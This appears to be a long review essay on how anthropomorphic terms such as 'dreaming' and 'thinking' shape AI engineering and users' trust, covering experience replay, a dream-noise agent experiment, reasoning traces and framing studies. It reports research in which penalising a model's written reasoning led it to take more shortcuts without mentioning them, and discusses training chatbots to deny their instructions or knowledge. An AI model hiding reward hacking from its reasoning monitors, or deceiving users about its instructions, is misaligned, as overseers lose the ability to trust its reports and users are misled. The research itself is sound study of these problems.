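ALFWorld's standard test set has 274 tasks. With that many in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. To show that the word's effect is 3 points larger with the short request than with the full rules, the researcher would need about 6,000 questions in each of the four cells, because a difference between two differences is noisier than either one.

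Using the same questions for both wordings can considerably reduce the number needed. If changing the wording improves the outcome on 6.5 percent of questions and worsens it on 3.5 percent, about 870 questions are enough. Asking many questions about the same notes increases the number needed, because one bad consolidation can spoil all the answers. With 30 questions per set of notes and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, the original 3,030 questions become about 11,800. Consolidating many different sets of notes and asking a few questions about each is therefore better.

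An increase in invented content may be easier to detect if it is as large as in the hypothetical example of the clerk and the storyteller, where "dream" raised the error rate from 2.28 to 4.8 percent. Detecting an increase of that size would take only about 840 independent entries in each group. But nobody knows whether the true effect is close to that size, and a small experiment that found no significant difference wouldn't show that the word is harmless. To show that, a researcher would need to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, say one extra invented entry in a hundred, and collect enough data to rule out an increase that large.

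## What engineers infer from the names they choose

A label can change a system even if the model never sees it, because engineers may build what the label suggests. An engineer who calls a clean-up job "dreaming" might divide it into sleep stages, as OpenClaw's developers did, or conclude that an agent's dreams should be strange. Each feature borrowed this way is a separate guess that may help or do harm, and engineers can't tell which from the name.

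### Experience replay

At least one very successful machine learning technique has a counterpart in the brain. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described "experience replay" for programs that learn by trial and error. After each action, the program stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Later it draws old records and learns from them again.

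The method became famous in 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* to train networks on 49 Atari games. Such a network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each update moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best next action, where the factor γ reduces that value because it lies in the future. The program kept about a million recent records and drew 32 of them at random for each update.

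Random draws matter because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. If the player's paddle stays at the left edge of the screen for a minute, a network that learns from the frames in order adjusts to the left edge and loses some of what it had learned about the right. Random draws mix frames from both sides. When Mnih and colleagues switched off replay and changed nothing else, the score on Breakout fell from 317 to 10, and on Space Invaders from 1,089 to 373.

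Sleeping brains also replay recent experience, and Mnih and colleagues called their method biologically inspired. But the gain came from storing and mixing records, and the program replays old frames while it is playing. Long-Ji Lin's main argument for replay in 1992 was that experience can be hard to collect, so it is wasteful to use each piece only once. These results give engineers no reason to extend the analogy by limiting replay to a separate, sleep-like phase.

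Biology may have helped more with a refinement of experience replay. Rats seem to replay surprising or rewarding experiences more often than others. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Tom Schaul and colleagues made their program draw a record more often when the network's prediction for it had been further off. The program did better than one that drew records purely at random on 41 of 49 games. They cited the rat studies, though computer scientists already had methods that dealt with the largest errors first. Wherever the idea came from, Schaul and colleagues turned it into a precise rule and tested a program that followed it against one that didn't.

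### An agent with distorted dreams

In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel borrowed in the other direction, using an idea from machine learning to explain dreams. A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Engineers often prevent this by adding random noise to the examples. Hoel proposed that the strangeness of dreams similarly keeps the brain from overfitting to one repetitive day.

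The mathematics behind the engineers' trick is simple for a curve f that should pass near a point (x, y). Suppose an engineer shifts x by a small random amount ε, with mean zero and variance σ². Near the best fit, the average squared error is roughly

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)²

The last term is large where the curve is steep, so training on noisy examples favours a smoother curve. Christopher Bishop showed this for neural networks in 1995. The result depends on averaging over many noisy copies of each example.

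Under Hoel's hypothesis, an agent might also benefit from distorted dreams. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, mostly from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each day contained about as many words as an American reads or hears in a day. Every night the agent read the day's transcript and its existing notes, then added, updated or merged notes. Its weights didn't change, and a size limit on the notes stopped it from keeping everything. After the tenth night, Zou asked it 84 answerable questions about what the user had said.

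Zou ran ten versions of the agent on each of three histories, for 30 runs in total. In eight versions, Zou corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the messages before each nightly rewrite. In four of these, the corruption was mostly plausible wrong details, so that a question about peaches became one about cherries, and sometimes a message from an earlier day. In the other four, half of the corrupted messages became random passages of *Moby-Dick*, and the rest had random words from the novel scattered through them.

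| Messages corrupted | Recall with wrong details | Recall with random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

The tenth version skipped the rewrite and kept only the latest messages that fitted within the limit. It recalled 14 percent.

Hoel expected distortion to help mainly with new situations, so Zou tested those too. Each history contained 12 facts about the user that nobody stated as an instruction. For example, one user only had about 15 minutes at a time and once abandoned a plant halfway through repotting. An agent that had learned this should split a later task into short parts. With a clean rewrite, the agent acted on 64 percent of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53 percent in tasks of a different kind. With the corrupted versions, it acted on 53 to 64 percent and 36 to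 44 percent respectively, so none did better than the clean one.

Claude recognised the random text and discarded it, so this noise couldn't smooth anything. In one run with 40 percent random text, the notes contained 112 remarks marking material as corrupted and nothing from *Moby-Dick*, although the instructions had never mentioned corruption. But the model stored the wrong details as facts. On questions whose correct answer still appeared in another message, the agent with 40 percent wrong details got only 40 percent right, compared with 75 percent after a clean rewrite.

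Zou concludes that a fair test needs a learner that can't separate dreams from reality so easily, such as a model fine-tuned on the corrupted days. Another problem is that the agent read only one version of each day, while noise smooths a curve because the errors in many copies cancel out. The agent also built its notes from the distorted day instead of the real one, whereas a dreaming brain has already lived through the day. A test closer to Hoel's idea would give the model the true transcript along with several distorted ones.

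The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Each history had 12 facts, so a single fact counts for 8 percentage points, and the standard deviation between histories ranged from 5 to 27 points. Zou tested only one model. The size limit also never removed a whole note, so the agent may have had little need to generalise.

Another expectation based on human memory failed more clearly. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired" often falsely remember seeing "sleep" as well. No version of Zou's agent made this mistake, because it reads its memory from a file and can't read back a word it never wrote down. An engineer who takes "memory" literally would therefore look for a kind of mistake the agent doesn't make.

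Zou did not test the wording of the prompt. Every version that rewrote its notes received instructions that begin "You are the sleeping mind of a personal assistant" and recommend keeping the gist and letting one-off details fade. The rise from 14 to 76 percent shows that rewriting notes works better than keeping the latest messages. A plainly worded prompt might have done as well or better, since advice to let details fade could easily have made the agent miss some answers.

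### Written reasoning as thought

The word "thinking" has probably influenced engineers much more than "dreaming" has. Companies use "thinking" for the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this text "intermediate tokens" and argue that the usual name has misled researchers. Developers train models to produce readable text because people expect thoughts to be readable, and researchers treat longer text as a sign of more effort because hard problems take people longer. DeepSeek's researchers celebrated an "aha moment" when their R1 model wrote words that a person might use after a sudden insight.

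Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from mazes. Nobody can check pages of rambling English mechanically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch on the written record of a search algorithm called A\*. To find a path, A\* gives each cell n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) estimates the number left by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly examines the waiting cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. The trace records every cell the algorithm adds or examines, so a program can verify each step.

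Networks trained on 500,000 mazes with solutions but no traces solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the same kind. Those trained with correct traces solved 79.9 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. Networks trained with the shuffled traces solved 83.3 percent. On more cave-like mazes, shuffled traces led to 89.1 percent solved, compared with 56.2 percent for correct ones.

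In one case, further training with rewards for correct solutions made the traces less trustworthy. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the network first trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

Trace length was an equally unreliable sign of effort. On familiar mazes, the networks wrote longer traces when A\* needed more steps (rank correlation 0.98), but on unfamiliar mazes there was almost no relationship (0.02). Kambhampati and colleagues add that a network trained on complicated mazes often wrote very long traces for an empty grid, where the path is obvious.

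These experiments show that a trace can help a network without describing how to solve the problem. The networks with shuffled traces had seen half a million examples in which the trace had no bearing on the solution, so they had to find the path in some other way. The experiments don't rule out that a network trained on correct traces uses them. When such a network solved a familiar maze, its entire trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time, although in a smaller experiment this fell to 51.8 percent on the longest searches, which were harder than any in training.

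Kambhampati and colleagues overreach in places. They dismiss the "aha" because they say a model has no internal state for it to report, since each step of the computation differs from the last only by one more token of input. But a model's activations do change as the text grows, as Sofroniew and colleagues saw with Claude's "desperate" vector, and researchers could look for a similar change around "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues also write that DeepSeek's model became less accurate when the company retrained it to reason in readable English. DeepSeek did report a slight loss from rewarding the model for keeping to one language, but the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, against 71.0 for its less readable predecessor. R1 also had other extra training, so these scores don't show how retraining for readability affected accuracy.

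Training can make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that penalised a model's written reasoning. The penalty cut the model's use of shortcut-related terms by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

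### When a trace is informative

An unreliable trace can still contain evidence. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes text that forms part of a model's computation from text that rationalises an answer afterwards. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests telling them apart by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps without rewriting them. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

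A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its final answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misplaced a point, which led it to find a sign error. That step raised the probability of its correct final answer from about 52 to 94 percent, so in this case the written doubt seems to have helped the model correct its work, as a reader would assume.

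However, an earlier step in the same solution used very similar words to raise the possibility of an error, but it made no difference. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible.

Du and colleagues also found that turning on a small model's "thinking" mode helped mostly by raising the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step, from 24 to 61 percent. They infer that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't follow, because each of the 50 continuations included the rest of the reasoning, so a high probability of success at the start could equally mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

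*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a more exact standard for judging reasoning traces than whether they show "thinking". A trace is sufficient if it reduces uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds little to what the trace already provides, and necessary if the model uses it. A trace that searches the wrong maze is neither sufficient nor complete. The step that exposed the sign error appears to have been necessary, at least in the sense that the model did much better with it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an average match of 61.9 percent between the visible steps and the formation of the answer inside the model, so a single verdict on all written reasoning would often be wrong.

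Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate text may sometimes be meaningful, but object to assuming that it is. Their neutral name also encourages developers to optimise the text purely for accuracy, or to replace words with vectors that have no translation, since these options are open if the text needn't mean anything to people. Kambhampati and colleagues think this could produce better answers. It would also remove evidence like the sign-error step, so engineers would need another way to find out what had gone wrong.

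### Predicting an assistant as if it were a person

Marks and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend that developers predict the Assistant's behaviour by thinking about its psychology, since the Assistant is a character learned largely from human writing. They limit this advice to the character and consider it riskier to attribute beliefs or goals to the underlying network.

Reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person can affect practical decisions. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the chatbot to deny having any, or to reply that it can't share them. Either reply keeps the instructions secret, but a person who learns to give the first is learning to lie. Marks and colleagues expect the same of the Assistant, so they prefer the second. They use a similar comparison to explain the effect of requesting insecure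 code during training. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

This way of thinking fits several otherwise strange results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it said that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the late nineteenth century would have. Researchers trained another model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of harmful AI made it behave worse.

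Most of this evidence came before the theory that explains it. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it, and a theory deserves less credit for explaining a known result than for predicting it. The recommendation about confidential instructions would make a better test, because a developer could train two copies of a model, one on each reply, and measure how often each copy lies about something else.

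The theory is also rather hard to disprove. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an actor given contradictory directions. They may be right, but if developers can blame every inhuman mistake on a poor performance, no mistake will count against the theory. Developers need to specify in advance which mistakes would be evidence against it.

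Human analogies can also lead an engineer to look for a problem in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Games come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character is honest, so an engineer who searched the model for signs of lying would find none, though the system as a whole deceives its users.

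A developer could make many of the same predictions without psychology by asking what kind of text usually contains a given reply. Asking what kind of person would give that reply is quicker, which is enough to justify mental language by Dennett's standard. The advice is compatible with Kambhampati and colleagues' main point, because a character's traits can be a good guide to what an assistant will do next even if its written reasoning is a poor record of how it reached an answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a model treats this reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts.

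### Metaphors and human judgement

Psychologists have some evidence that dropping a metaphor where it stops fitting is harder than engineers may think, even if they mean it only as shorthand. Psychologists disagree about this evidence, and they gathered it from the general public rather than from engineers.

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how a fictional city should respond to rising crime. Some read a report that called crime a "beast" ravaging the city, and others read one that called it a "virus". In one experiment, 71 percent of the "beast" readers proposed more enforcement, such as extra police, compared with 54 percent of the "virus" readers. When asked what had influenced them, nearly everyone cited the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. This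 order matters for software because an engineer usually sees a component's name before reading its code.

Gerard Steen and colleagues did not find the effect in the four experiments of *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also measured opinions beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in two further experiments in 2015, and argued that researchers had to account for a shift in public opinion on crime. The effect is probably real in some conditions but too fragile to assume in others. Crime policy also differs from debugging, where an engineer can run the program and discover the mistake.

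In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner gave students problems about simple electric circuits. Students who pictured current as flowing water did better on combinations of batteries, which behave like water tanks. Those who pictured a moving crowd did better on resistors, which behave like gates. The results were weaker when the researchers taught students one picture or the other. An analogy seems to help most when its structure matches the problem, so a single name might lead an engineer to reason well about one fault and badly about another.

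Very little research tests engineers directly. The maze and dream experiments show whether an idea works once somebody has built it, but not whether a name gave anyone the idea. None of the studies above gave engineers the same system under two names. A researcher could easily do this by giving two groups of developers identical documentation, except that the job is called "dreaming" in one version and "merging notes" in the other. Both groups would then look for a planted fault and predict whether the agent keeps what it has learned after someone deletes the notes file. McDermott's warning that a wishful name misleads the programmer who chose it is plausible, but it rests mostly on what he observed in his colleagues and himself.

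## Experiments on how AI is described to people

Researchers have tested readers more directly than engineers. They usually assign people at random to different descriptions of the same system.

Some of these experiments found almost no difference and others found large ones, but they didn't all change the same thing. Some replaced human verbs with mechanical ones, while others told people that a system was skilled, childlike, caring or manipulative.

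### A choice between two invented products

Inie and colleagues grouped their sixteen invented products into eight pairs of the same type, such as two drones or two health apps. For each pair, participants read a pitch that described one product in human terms and a neutral pitch for the other, with the pitches randomly assigned. They then had to choose the product they would trust more.

The forced choice means people don't have to express trust as a number, which is hard to do consistently. Assigning the pitches at random also keeps a product's popularity from biasing the result. In the first study, 258 of 320 people trusted a shopping app called Shoppr more than its rival, WardrobEase. Of those 258, 133 had read the human pitch for Shoppr and 125 the neutral one, so the wording seems to have made little difference. But when one product is such a clear favourite, few people are undecided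 enough for the wording to sway them.

Over two studies, participants picked the product described in human terms in 51.0 percent of 4,985 choices about personal trust, which isn't significantly different from half. They picked it 50.9 percent of the time when asked which product would give its users better output. The margin of error on each figure is about 1.4 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, describing a product in human terms would make people only about 5 points more likely to choose it.

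The first study, with 333 participants, did produce an exception. Human versions won 56.5 percent of the personal-trust choices in the cognizer category, which credits a product with thought, knowledge or memory. But only four products had cognizer pitches, so the reason could have been either the wording or the products. In the second study, Inie and colleagues moved each category to a different set of products. The percentages show how often people chose the human version as the one they would trust for themselves:

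| Products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation apps and personal assistants | Cognizer: 56.5% | Agency: 55.0% |
| Vehicles and drones | Agency: 47.3% | Biological metaphor: 49.2% |
| Legal and health programs | Biological metaphor: 47.6% | Communicator: 51.1% |
| Tutors and shopping apps | Communicator: 51.6% | Cognizer: 49.8% |

Cognizer wording had no effect on preferences for the tutors and shopping apps. People still preferred human wording for the original four products, although those pitches now used agency wording. People may therefore like human wording for certain products, whichever kind it is. Even that is uncertain, because a separate group in the second study judged which products would give better output and chose the human versions of the same four products only 49.9 percent of the time.

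Inie and colleagues also compared groups of participants and found that responses differed significantly by age, but not by gender, education, socio-economic status or computer knowledge. The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human wording, while the 37 who were older strongly preferred neutral wording. There is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66, so this is probably chance.

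The participants' comments suggest that they mostly thought about what could go wrong. One trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people, and others said they would rather let it choose a restaurant than an investment. A few misunderstood the neutral pitches. One person preferred a legal program because "this one doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate", although the neutral pitch had only renamed the networks. Another took "automatic pattern matching" to mean that an email program wasn't AI. Plain descriptions can evidently also mislead people who don't recognise what they refer to.

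### The same articles in two vocabularies

The pitches were each under 80 words, so they may have been too short to change anyone's mind. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages to read. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix, into a version that described the systems in human terms and a neutral version.

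The edits replaced verbs associated with people and presented the system as a tool instead of an actor. For example, the human packet on language models has the phrase "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral packet has "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". The recommendation systems are called "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.

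The participants were Americans with no background in computer science. They answered questions about AI, read one packet and then answered again. A reading test checked that they had followed the articles, and 815 people remained after exclusions. Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes:

- how much responsibility the user, the developer and the AI system each bear when something goes wrong (three outcomes)
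- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will match human doctors and teachers, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace human experts and human company (six outcomes, plus their average)
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The effect of human wording is the change among people who read the human version minus the change among people who read the neutral one. On the last question, for instance, readers of either language-model packet became 0.13 points more positive on a five-point scale. Readers of the recommendation packets became 0.10 points more positive with human wording and 0.05 with neutral wording. Averaged over the two technologies, the effect of human wording was 0.025 points.

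Hou and colleagues analysed these differences with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect. For the question about society, the data were 8.2 times as probable if the wording had no effect. The researchers count this as moderate evidence, since it is above 3 but not above 10, their threshold for strong evidence.

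When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether readers expected AI to be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. Among readers of the language-model packets, the share who expected this rose by 4 percentage points with human wording and fell by 1 with neutral wording. One such difference among thirteen outcomes is not surprising.

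The combined results favoured wording having no effect on how people ranked users, developers and AI systems for blame. This bears on the common criticism that human wording draws attention away from companies. In the neutral version of the recommendation packet, companies "use" the systems to influence what people buy, while in the human version the systems do the influencing. But the blame questions were about other cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, so people might still judge a company differently depending on how its own failure was worded.

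### An alarming text for comparison

The null result would mean little if nothing could have changed people's answers in a single session, so Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI, including one on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings when he left Google. These readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors for a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively.

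The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about safety testing were different the second time. The change in questions can't explain the fall, because the four groups who read ordinary articles answered the same questions and became slightly more confident. The alarming text lowered both scores by about half a point compared with those groups.

The subject of the ordinary articles also seems to have mattered more than their vocabulary. Every group agreed less with the second set of statements about losing control of AI, which included more extreme ones, such as humans being unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by about 0.7 points among readers of articles about recommendation systems and by about 0.35 among readers of articles about language models. Within each technology, the two versions of the article differed by at most 0.12 points.

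The evidence for no effect is weaker than the count of twelve outcomes suggests. A Bayes factor depends on how large the researchers expect an effect to be if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical size of around half a point on the five-point scales, about the size of the alarming text's effect. Their data are good evidence against an effect that large, but not against one of a tenth of a point.

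They also repeated the separate analyses of each technology with an expected effect half as large. The number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect then fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. In 24 of these 26 comparisons the data still leaned towards no effect, so the general conclusion holds, but with much less confidence.

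Before and after reading, the participants also described a picture of someone chatting with a program, and GPT-5.4 counted the human terms they used. There was strong evidence that the human version of the language-model packet made no difference to this count. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the alarming text increased it, but their Bayes factor is 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

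### A toddler, an executive and a caring chatbot

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) changed people's judgements of a travel chatbot by telling them, in a single sentence, that it was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. They chose four kinds to vary how competent and warm the chatbot sounded: a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler and an inexperienced teenager. The participants then used the chatbot to plan a trip from Montreal.

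The chatbot was really one of five customer-service workers typing replies, and the workers didn't know which description a participant had read. This kept the quality of the service about the same for everyone. Separate participants read a description and rated their interest without using the chatbot. All these ratings run from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
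|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who hadn't | 1.50 | 2.95 |

A description that promised competence attracted people but made them like the same service less after they used it. Khadpe and colleagues explain that people judge a system against what they expected, so one described as a "toddler" pleasantly surprises them when it can book flights. However, a company that described its system this way would attract fewer customers.

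A second experiment suggests that much of the effect came from the "toddler" description. It tested five descriptions of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Willingness to keep using the chatbot was 4.42 for "toddler", about 3.5 for "young student" and "recent graduate", and 3.35 for "trained professional". The differences among the four descriptions other than "toddler" were not significant. People may judge a chatbot more generously when it is described as a toddler. A human expert operated this chatbot, so the contrast would presumably be smaller with one that often failed.

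By contrast, participants who had read one of the warmer descriptions were more willing to cooperate with the chatbot (4.23 against 3.85) and had longer conversations with it (an average of 101 words against 82). But an analysis of the kinds of words in the conversations found no significant differences.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Everyone then talked to the same chatbot, which Zewe describes in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* as offering mental health support. People who thought it cared about them also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

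Part of this result is correlational. The experiment randomly assigned what people read, but not whether they believed it, and someone inclined to trust chatbots may be more likely to believe that one cares. Comparing people only by what they read avoids this problem, and Zewe reports that the statements influenced how people saw the chatbot.

The statements also changed how people wrote to the chatbot. Because its replies depend on what the user types, a description on a web page can affect a model's output even if the model never receives that description. A user who expects sympathy may confide more and get a more sympathetic answer, which would seem to confirm the description.

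*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment in which higher expectations of AI improved people's performance through a placebo effect. A researcher who compares two systems under different names could therefore mistake the effect of the names for a difference between the systems.

### "Algorithm", "AI" and "trustworthy"

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people one of ten terms that researchers use for decision-making software. The participants rated statements about the software, such as that it "has intentions". They rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than software described by most of the other terms, particularly "computer program" and "technical system", and as more capable than, for example, an "algorithm" or an "automated system".

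These impressions did not carry over to specific tasks. The same people compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, including weather forecasting and diagnosing mental illness. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence". The largest difference was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 points between the highest-rated and lowest-rated tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a system with a human, they may think of every term as just "not a human".

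In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one story, a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in another it evaluated his phone calls with customers. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Average trust in the system to evaluate Chris ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, depending on the term. Trust in it to assign his work was higher and varied less, from 4.60 to 5.28. Of all the terms, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" the most to evaluate Chris and the least to assign his work.

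Langer and colleagues' results fit poorly with the view that humanlike terms lead to trust by making a system seem capable. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more humanlike and more capable than most of the alternatives, yet people trusted it less than three of them. But the terms changed what people thought the system was, as well as how human it sounded. Someone who reads "robot" may picture a factory machine, for example, and "sophisticated" is a compliment.

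In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the effect of calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable". Some philosophers think machines can be reliable but only people can be trustworthy, because trust involves relying on someone's goodwill. The researchers gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then asked them about AI that helps drivers.

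Labelling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had no significant effect on how much people blamed it in three hypothetical situations, how accountable they held it or how confident they would be using it. Blame ratings averaged 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable", and the margin of error makes a true difference of more than about 0.14 unlikely. Overall acceptance of the technology didn't differ significantly either.

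Two of the eight questions that made up the acceptance score did show an effect. People who had read about "trustworthy AI" agreed more that such systems would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that they "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). With eight questions, the first result could easily be chance. The second probably isn't, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have been repeating what they had just read, since the definition of trustworthy AI included the statement that it "should care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles". This result is therefore weak evidence about the word "trustworthy" itself.

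### Claims or grammar

These results may differ because people respond to claims about what a system can do or what it wants, and mostly ignore whether the verbs are human ones. "This chatbot cares about you" and "this chatbot is like a toddler" give the reader new information. "The model thinks about the problem" may give no more than "the model processes the problem", because readers no longer take "thinks" literally.

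The best support comes from Khadpe and colleagues, who compared the chatbot to a person in every description, so the large differences between descriptions can't have come from human wording as such. People who read no metaphor expected an ease of use of 2.99, close to the 3.10 among people who expected a professional or an executive. Comparing the chatbot to a competent human thus raised expectations very little, while comparing it to an incompetent one lowered them a lot. The alarming text in Hou and colleagues' study also fits, because it made new claims about AI, while the edited packets kept the claims roughly constant.

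The explanation is less convincing for the differences between studies, because the studies also differ in what people judged. Khadpe and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked participants about the chatbot they had just used. Hou and colleagues asked about doctors, teachers and society, and a few human verbs in an article about Netflix have little bearing on those. Inie and colleagues asked about the product, but their pitches also explained what it did. Readers who know that a truck drives itself have less need to draw conclusions from the wording than readers who know only that a chatbot resembles a toddler.

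Claims of ability are also hard to separate from grammar. A stockbroking app that "understands current news stories" seems to have an ability that one which "processes" them may lack. But cognizer wording didn't help the tutors and shopping apps, as it should have if such claims reliably increased trust. Either the participants saw no extra claim in "understands", or the claim didn't matter to them. Even when people notice claims of ability, the claims don't always increase trust. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, they increased interest beforehand and reduced satisfaction afterwards.

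A direct test would vary the claim and the grammar separately:

| | Human wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ability | "It remembers everything you tell it." | "It stores everything you enter." |
| Weak ability | "It often forgets what you tell it." | "It often loses what you enter." |

If the explanation is right, trust should differ between the rows and hardly at all between the columns. None of these experiments included all four combinations. One that did could also reveal an interaction, for example if people more readily forgive a program that "forgets" their data than one that "loses" it.

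### What readers already know

All these experiments measured the effect of a single exposure, usually in less than an hour. Their participants had already encountered human wording many times, and 89 percent of Hou and colleagues' sample had used a chatbot. A neutral packet can't undo years of hearing that computers think and remember, so the experiments estimate the effect of a little more human wording, not of all the wording people have absorbed. If the effect of that earlier wording has already reached its limit, another seven pages will add nothing. Testing this would take much longer experiments or participants who have heard very little about AI.

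The researchers also relied mainly on what people said about themselves. Khadpe and colleagues recorded conversations, but none of the researchers tested whether a description made people accept more wrong answers.

None of the experiments tested a feature name such as "dreaming". If people respond mainly to claims, the name's effect should depend on what claim they infer from it. They may trust the agent more if they conclude that it gets wiser overnight, and less if they think of nightmares or nonsense.

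Questions with right answers could catch such misunderstandings. Hou and colleagues asked nine about the articles, but used them only to exclude careless readers. They excluded people who failed this test or had studied computer science, which removed 38 of the 200 people in the neutral language-model group and 25 from the human-wording group. The difference could be chance, or the neutral version might have been harder to follow. An easy way to find out would be to compare the two groups' answers to each question without excluding anyone for a low score.

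## Experiments on systems that act human and how people rely on them

Users encounter a program's voice, first name or apologies every day, so these features could affect them more than a description of the software would. Researchers have studied such features for more than thirty years, but mostly by asking people how much they trust a system. Fewer have recorded whether people follow its advice, and fewer still have reported the results separately for good and bad advice.

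### Computers as social actors

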